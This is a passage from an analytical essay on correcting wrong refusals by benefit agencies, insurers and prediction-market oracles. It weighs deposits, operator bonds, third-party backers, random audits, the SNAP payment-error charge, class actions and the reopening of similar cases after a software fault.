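UMA's main defence against dishonest voting is to take money from voters in the minority, which punishes honest voters whenever the majority is wrong. Holders of UMA's currency also want the oracle to be trusted, because the currency would fall in value if people stopped using the oracle. In May 2026 all of that currency was worth about $46 million. A month later UMA's voters faced a dispute over a $345 million market on peace with Iran, about whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" (Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Even if traders had only part of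 that sum left to win or lose, a false result could have been worth more than all the currency meant to prevent it.

Many voters also bet on the questions they judge. Devor reports that the financial magazine Barron's took a random sample of 50 votes. In 36 of them, some voters had money on the question, and all of those voters chose the answer that paid them. The Wall Street Journal found a voter with a financial stake in only about one dispute in five, but it also found that the ten largest accounts held more than half of the votes in most disputes (Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*). One voter who admitted to betting on the questions he judged told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that votes by people with a stake had not changed any result.

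People who follow a question closely tend to have a stake in the answer. An insurer's own reviewers, for example, know its rules better than any outsider, but the insurer pays their salaries.

Liu and colleagues propose two safeguards. First, a vote would go ahead only if the voters who could decide it had more to lose than anyone could gain from a false result. For a possible gain of $1 million and a 65 per cent majority, voters would together have to stake at least $1.54 million. Second, anyone could ask a trusted reviewer to check the vote afterwards. The reviewer would not change the payout, but could take the stakes of those who had voted for a false answer to compensate the victims. In a simulation with real Polymarket data, voters needed only modest payment to take part, no more than about $120 in 99 per cent of the markets that qualified, under the middle set of assumptions.

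A deposit that penalizes people for being wrong works only if the question has a right answer. In 2025, traders disputed a prediction market of more than $200 million on whether Volodymyr Zelensky had worn a suit, after the Ukrainian president appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. It makes little sense to punish someone for being wrong about a question like that, or about whether a patient should get five more days of nursing. A deposit suits such disputes much less than it suits one that a payslip can settle.

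### What changes when the challenger is a refused claimant

A Polymarket trader who disputes an answer has money to bet with, has read the rules and gets a result within a week. Someone who has just been refused £2,000 by an agency may have none of these advantages.

The most obvious difference is access to cash. The 15 per cent deposit on a £2,000 claim is £300. If one in five wrongly refused people can find £30 but not £300, ten of the 50 people with large claims won't contest the decision, and reviewers will correct 72 errors instead of 80. The eight lost corrections would have been worth £16,000 to people who were short of money. A long review makes this worse, because people can't use the deposit money until the reviewers decide.

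Fear of losing the deposit matters less than one might expect if people know their case is good. Laboratory studies often find that people mind a loss about twice as much as they enjoy an equal gain. If people who have been refused count the lost deposit double, the chance of winning they need before contesting is worthwhile rises from 13 to 23 per cent for a 15 per cent deposit. That is still far below the 80 per cent chance of someone with a good case. Someone who thinks of the refused money as already theirs may weigh it just as heavily as the deposit, which would bring the threshold back to 13 per cent.

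When decision letters are too vague for people to judge their own cases, fear of losing a deposit can stop them from filing. If everyone assumes a 17 per cent chance of winning, the 500 people with large claims still file with a 15 per cent deposit, as the discussion of reasons showed. If they also weigh losses twice as heavily as gains, they stop too, and no error reaches a reviewer.

Biased reviewers do the most harm. If they favour the agency and reverse only 12 per cent of the wrong refusals, a 15 per cent deposit deters all 100 wrongly refused people from filing, and the agency appears to make no mistakes. With free filing, the same reviewers would still correct 12 errors, and the 88 rejected complaints would leave a record that a journalist or a court could examine. If the agency kept the deposits and reviewers rejected all 100 good cases, it would gain £16,500 as well as keeping the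 £110,000 it owed the claimants.

### Who else could put down the money

The simplest answer is for the operator alone to post a bond, as a proposer does. For each refusal, the agency would deposit the disputed sum plus £600 with an outside body. A successful challenger would get the disputed sum directly from that body, and the agency would forfeit the £600. The agency could not avoid payment by ignoring the ruling, as some platforms do, because the outside body would already hold the money.

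The 1,000 refusals would need a deposit of £1.7 million. At 5 per cent interest, holding it for a month would cost the agency about £7,000, or £7 per refusal. A large organisation can put up money far more cheaply than someone who has just lost a benefit.

But a bond from the operator doesn't discourage weak challenges. If filing is free, all 1,000 people file, the reviewers wrongly reverse 90 sound refusals, and the agency forfeits £54,000 on decisions it got right. Adding the 15 per cent deposit would solve this, unless the winner also received the whole £600. Someone rightly refused £200 would then have a 10 per cent chance of £800, and all 450 weak small claims would be worth filing again. The winner could receive up to about £170 without bringing these claims back, which is more than enough to cover the £10 of effort. *Bonds*, from Cartesi, another blockchain project, describes repaying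 honest parties' costs as one purpose of a bond. The rest of the £600 could go to a public fund.

Deposits could also depend on income. If the one person in five who cannot raise £300 never has to put down more than £30, all 100 wrongly refused people can file, and reviewers again correct 80 errors. But £30 is only 1.5 per cent of a £2,000 claim, so the 90 poorer people with weak large claims also file, and nine of them win. Waiving the deposit would bring in another 90 people with weak small claims and nine more wrong approvals. A low cap is therefore better than a waiver, as long as the poorest claimants can manage £30.

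A third party could put down the deposit for a share of the winnings. On a good £2,000 claim, a backer who takes 10 per cent earns £160 on average and loses £60 in forfeited deposits, which leaves £100 to pay for checking the file. The same share of a good £200 claim leaves only £10. On a weak £2,000 claim the backer loses £250 on average, so backers would have good reason to refuse it, and a refusal would be a useful warning to the claimant.

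Backers would have difficulty finding the good claims. If the letters are vague and a backer has to read all 500 files with £2,000 at stake to find the 50 good ones, the work pays only if each file costs less than £10 to check. For the small claims the limit is £1. This is the verifier's dilemma again, and it would lead backers to concentrate on large claims with clear reasons, whose owners need a backer's help least, apart from the cash.

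A trade union or charity that wants no profit could back all 100 good claims. This would tie up £16,500 and lose £3,300 on average, or £33 per person. If a single coding fault caused the 50 wrong £200 refusals, a commercial backer who understood it would have to check only once, and could expect to make about £500 from the 50 claims together. The backer would also risk losing all 50, because reviewers who missed the fault in one file would probably miss it in the others.

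## Errors nobody contests: audits and group claims

Fees, deposits and backers matter only if somebody thinks a decision is worth contesting. In the running example, nobody complains about the 50 wrong approvals. Nobody contests a £5 underpayment if filing takes £10 worth of effort. Some people never learn there was a decision to contest, like those in Michigan whose fraud notices did not reach them in time. FRAC (2026), an American anti-hunger group, describes food assistance applicants who cannot get through to the caseworker for their required interview. The state records a proper refusal because the applicant "failed" to complete the interview.

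Two law professors, Marcus and Engstrom (2026), argue that the American guarantee of due process should cover this gap. They think it should govern how courts ensure that decisions are accurate on a large scale, as well as the procedures they offer to people able to use them.

### Checking a random sample

Suppose the agency picks 100 of its 1,000 refusals at random and pays experts £300 a file to interview the person, fetch missing records and work out the right answer. They will find about 10 wrong refusals. If p is the true share of wrong refusals and n the number of files, the typical error in the estimate, called the standard error, is:

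√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points

About 19 samples in 20 would put the error rate between 4 and 16 per cent. That range is wide, but a reversal rate can't be used to estimate the error rate even this precisely, because it depends on who contests a decision. The agency would have to check four times as many files to halve the range.

Auditors can also measure the effect of a fee by sampling the refusals that still stand after review. Reviewers reversed the decision in 17 per cent of challenges both when filing was free and when it cost £170, but more of the remaining refusals are wrong when there is a fee. With free filing, 20 of the remaining 830 are wrong (2.4 per cent), compared with 60 of 915 with the fee (6.6 per cent). The agency would need to sample about 400 files from each group to be confident of the difference.

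But the audit is an expensive way to correct mistakes. It costs £30,000 and finds 10 wrong refusals, or £3,000 for each. If people know whether their refusal was wrong, and only the 100 who were wrongly refused appeal, 100 reviews at £100 each correct 80 refusals, or £125 for each. Shavell describes appeals as monitoring "from below by an informed party". An auditor does not know which files are wrong, so has to open the sound ones too.

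An audit can still deter errors in the files nobody opens. In Shavell's model, an auditor checks a share p of decisions, corrects the wrong ones and imposes a penalty k for each. If a wrong decision gains the decider G, the decider chooses the right one when:

p × k > (1 − p) × G

If auditors check one refusal in ten, the penalty has to exceed nine times the sum withheld, which is £1,800 for a small claim and £18,000 for a large one. In the example, the agency would repay £11,000 to the ten people in the sample and pay about £99,000 in penalties. The total, £110,000, equals what it had saved through its 100 wrong refusals. Accurate auditors never penalise a correct refusal, so this penalty would not push the agency into paying weak claims, as a large charge for lost appeals could. But the other 90 people wrongly refused would still not get their money.

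Shavell finds that either audits or appeals can be better, depending on what an audit costs and how far decisions stray when decision-makers face only the threat of appeal. An agency can use appeals to correct the errors people recognise and a small audit to find out how many they miss.

### What American audits have found

The United States already audits refusals of unemployment benefits this way. Every state must audit at least 150 cases a year for each of three kinds of refusal: too little past pay, the reason for losing the job, and later failures such as not looking for work, according to the policy brief *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025). States draw the samples every week and independent state investigators check them, according to a notice from the U.S. Department of Labor. In August 2025 the government renewed its authority to collect this information for another three years.

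Over ten years, between 9 and 19 per cent of refusals were wrong. In 2023, 11.3 per cent of refusals based on low past pay were wrong, affecting about 161,000 people.

The audits also exposed an error that refused workers could hardly have noticed or contested without knowing the rule involved. In 39 states, a worker whose pay was too low in the usual reference year may qualify on more recent pay. The Department of Labor found that, in states with such a rule, only 39 per cent of the workers refused for low pay received a decision on their recent pay.

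These samples are useful for finding large problems but unreliable for ranking similar states. From 146 cases, auditors estimated that 35 per cent of Georgia's low-pay refusals were wrong, far above the national figure. But in a U.S. Department of Labor example report for a fictional state, 128 cases give an estimate of 11.55 per cent, plus or minus 5.95 points. A state with a true rate of 7 per cent could easily get the same estimate as one with a rate of 15 per cent.

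A random sample also helps settle how many Medicare Advantage refusals are wrong, since the 2024 appeal figures were consistent with anything from about 100 to about 800 in every 1,000. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, examined 250 refusals of treatment that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019. It found that 13 per cent met Medicare's own rules for cover. Yet between 2014 and 2016, insurers had reversed about 75 per cent of the refusals that patients and doctors appealed.

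So the lower estimate was much nearer the truth, at least in 2019. Even so, many errors went uncorrected. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 1.5 million requests in 2018 and reversed 86,193 of those refusals on appeal. If 13 per cent of the refusals, or about 195,000, were wrong, more than half of the wrong ones stood, even if every reversal corrected a real error.

The same watchdog has since looked at admissions to nursing facilities. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that patients and doctors appealed 18 per cent of the refusals that 19 insurers issued in June 2024, and that the insurers reversed 95 per cent of the refusals appealed. The inspectors were worried about the 82 per cent that nobody appealed, but only a random sample of those could show how many were wrong.

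### Auditing only the payments

An audit that covers only one kind of error gives the operator a reason to make the other kind. In July 2025 Congress decided that, from October 2027, states will have to pay up to 15 per cent of the cost of benefits under SNAP, the US food assistance scheme. Each state's share will depend on its *payment error rate*. Auditors estimate this rate from a random sample of households that receive benefits, by adding up what the state overpaid and underpaid them and dividing by total payments. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, point out that wrongly refusing an eligible household does not count towards the rate.

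Suppose the agency in the running example faced a similar charge, based on its 50 wrong approvals out of 4,000. It could refuse the 200 most doubtful of the 4,000 approved claims, 40 of which it had wrongly approved. Its measured error rate would fall from 1.25 to 0.26 per cent. But it would also refuse 160 more people who were due the money, and its true error rate over all 5,000 decisions would rise from 3 to 5.4 per cent.

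Corinth (2026), in *Paying for Payment Errors*, works out which households a state would want to turn away. Accepting a household lowers the state's error rate only if the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the current rate. Suppose that rate is 10 per cent, and a household due $300 a month has changing wages that create a 30 per cent chance of a $150 mistake. The expected error is $45, or 15 per cent of the benefit, so accepting the household raises the state's rate. Accepting a pensioner with a steady income lowers it.

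SNAP caseloads fell by 10 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, although unemployment rose slightly. Some commentators blame the new charge, but the same law changed SNAP in other ways, so the fall alone does not show how much the charge contributed. CBPP (2026), a research group focused on low-income Americans, reports that some states have tried to cut errors partly by making it harder for eligible families to get benefits.

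The government audits SNAP refusals, but the new charge doesn't depend on the results. The error rate was 43.81 per cent in 2024, according to the Department of Agriculture (USDA) table *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). FRAC treats this as the share of people whom states wrongly refused or cut off. However, USDA also counts late or unclear notices and procedural mistakes as errors, so many of those decisions may have been right. A charge for wrong refusals would need a separate figure for wrong outcomes.

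The SNAP charge also makes a large bill depend on a small sample. The average standard error of a state's rate is about 1.1 points, while the bands that determine the bill are 2 points wide. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that, on its 2023 figures, Montana would have had a 52 per cent chance of owing 5 per cent of its benefit costs and a 48 per cent chance of owing nothing. Bigger samples would help, but Bauer and Schanzenbach estimate that the present reviews already cost about $100 million a year, or roughly $2,200 for each of the 45,467 cases. It would be cheaper to remove the bands, so that a small change in the estimate led to a small change in the bill. An older SNAP penalty, still in force, applies only if even the low end of the estimated range is too high two years in a row.

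### Auditors who share the agency's mistakes

The strongest evidence against relying on audits comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits. Its lawyers checked a random 5 to 10 per cent of draft decisions and asked the judges to correct any legal errors. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, by Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, uses nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 to test whether this worked. Random selection allowed the researchers to compare checked decisions with unchecked ones.

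The checks made no measurable difference to how often veterans appealed decisions or how often courts sent them back, according to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, Stanford's account of the study. The board reported that 91 to 95 per cent of its decisions were accurate. Yet when the team had passed a decision as free of errors and the veteran appealed anyway, the court sent it back nearly three quarters of the time. Those veterans probably had better cases than most, but this doesn't bias the comparison between checked and unchecked decisions, because decisions were chosen for checking at random.

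The researchers blame a very lenient definition of an error and the board's interest in its own score, which affected its funding. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later found shortcomings in how the board calculated its accuracy.

In the running example, suppose the 50 wrong £200 refusals happened because a programmer misread the income limit. If the agency manual the auditors use contains the same misreading, they will find about 5 wrong refusals in the sample of 100 instead of 10. A larger sample would make them more certain of the wrong figure without correcting it.

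Auditors can also report too many errors. If they are no better than the agency's ordinary reviewers, they will catch 8 of the 10 wrong refusals and object to 9 of the 90 right ones, so they will report a rate of 17 per cent. The agency could correct for this if it knew how often the auditors were mistaken:

(0.17 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10

To learn that, someone independent has to check the auditors' work. In SNAP, federal reviewers re-examine about a third of the cases that states have audited.

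### One claim for many people

A group claim lets many people share the cost of proving one mistake. Suppose a coding fault costs 50 people £200 each, and proving it takes £3,000 of legal work. None of them would spend £3,000 to recover £200. If they split the cost, each pays £60 for an 80 per cent chance of recovering £200, which is an expected recovery of £160.

How people become members of the group matters a great deal. If they have to sign up, and only 11.5 per cent do, as with Medicare Advantage appeals, the group has six members and cannot cover the cost. In many American class actions, the result covers everyone in the group unless they opt out, so it can reach people who never knew about the mistake. The GDPR has a weaker version. Under Article 80, a person can ask a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf, and member states may let such organisations act without being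 asked.

The class action over Robodebt helped even people who had never complained, because the settlement cancelled every debt based on income averaging. The class action over MiDAS, Michigan's fraud-detection system, is worth about $2,500 on average to each person it covers, before any legal fees, but it excludes most of the people the state accused. Veterans could not bring class actions in their specialist court until August 2018, when the judges agreed to hear claims about system-wide problems, according to the American Constitution Society (2018).

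Critics object that the lawyers often gain more than the members. Burch (2009) notes that people whose claims a lawyer handles together have little say over how the lawyer runs the case, and that the lawyer has to pursue the best result for the group. The lawyer may not do so in a case with 50 members and a fee of a quarter of the winnings. If the lawyer fights the case, the group recovers £8,000 on average, and the lawyer receives £2,000 of that for £3,000 worth of work. If the lawyer accepts £4,000 from the agency at the start, the lawyer earns £1,000 for very little work, and the members get £60 each instead of an average of £120.

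The problem shrinks as the group grows, since a group of 500 would earn the lawyer £20,000 on average for the same £3,000 of work. For small groups, the agency could pay for the lawyer's reasonable hours when it loses, so the fee would not depend on the size of the claims. A judge can also reject a bad settlement if someone tells the judge what the claims are worth.

*Statistical Adjudication*, a law review article, examines proposals for courts to group similar cases, decide a random sample and use the results to settle the rest. Suppose a court sampled 100 of the 1,000 refusals, found 10 wrong and awarded everybody a tenth of their claim. The agency would pay £110,000, exactly what it owed. However, the 100 people wrongly refused would each get only a tenth of their money, and the other 900 would share £99,000 they were not due. This would deter the agency as well as a perfect court could,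 but it would be a poor remedy for the people wrongly refused.

### Reopening like cases

Group claims would be unnecessary if the agency had to look for similar cases whenever it lost a challenge. Suppose one person wins a challenge and the reviewer traces the refusal to the misread income limit. The agency corrects the code, reruns all 5,000 decisions and finds the 50 wrong refusals. If it pays staff £20 to check each of them, it corrects all 50 for £1,000. Fifty separate challenges would cost £5,000 in reviews and £500 of people's time, and would correct only 40.

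This works much better for software than for clerks, because the agency can search its records for everyone to whom the program applied the wrong limit. HMRC did something similar when it used payroll records to clear 5,327 families. The search can work only if the agency keeps the old version of the program and the data it used, which is one reason Landau and colleagues want every automated government decision to be reproducible.

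Landau and colleagues also recommend that agencies monitor the number and subject of the challenges they receive, since a high rate may point to a fault. A low rate proves little where filing is difficult or expensive.

In Britain, section 27 of the Social Security Act 1998 limits what other claimants can gain when a test case shows that officials misread the law. Those claimants generally benefit only from the date of the ruling, and the government keeps what it underpaid them before then.

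A duty to reopen would also raise an agency's cost of losing the first challenge from £200 to £10,000. That would give it a good reason to test its software beforehand, but also a reason to quietly pay the first challenger the £200 before any reviewer could identify the fault. The duty would therefore have to apply when the agency concedes as well as when it loses, and the agency would have to record why it conceded.

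Rerunning the decisions may also reveal people the agency overpaid because of the same fault. If the agency demanded the money back, one person's successful appeal could leave others in debt for a mistake they did not make. Correcting only their future payments would avoid that.

Similar cases are harder to find when a decision depends on judgement or on a model with thousands of learned weights. If a reviewer decides that one patient should have had five more days of nursing, no search will list everyone else who should have had them. The insurer could instead check a random sample of similar refusals and reopen the whole group if enough of the sample were wrong. If each review costs £100 and reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors, reopening a group of £2,000 refusals returns more to the people wrongly refused than the reviews cost when more than one in 16 refusals is wrong. For £200 refusals,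 more than five in eight would have to be wrong.
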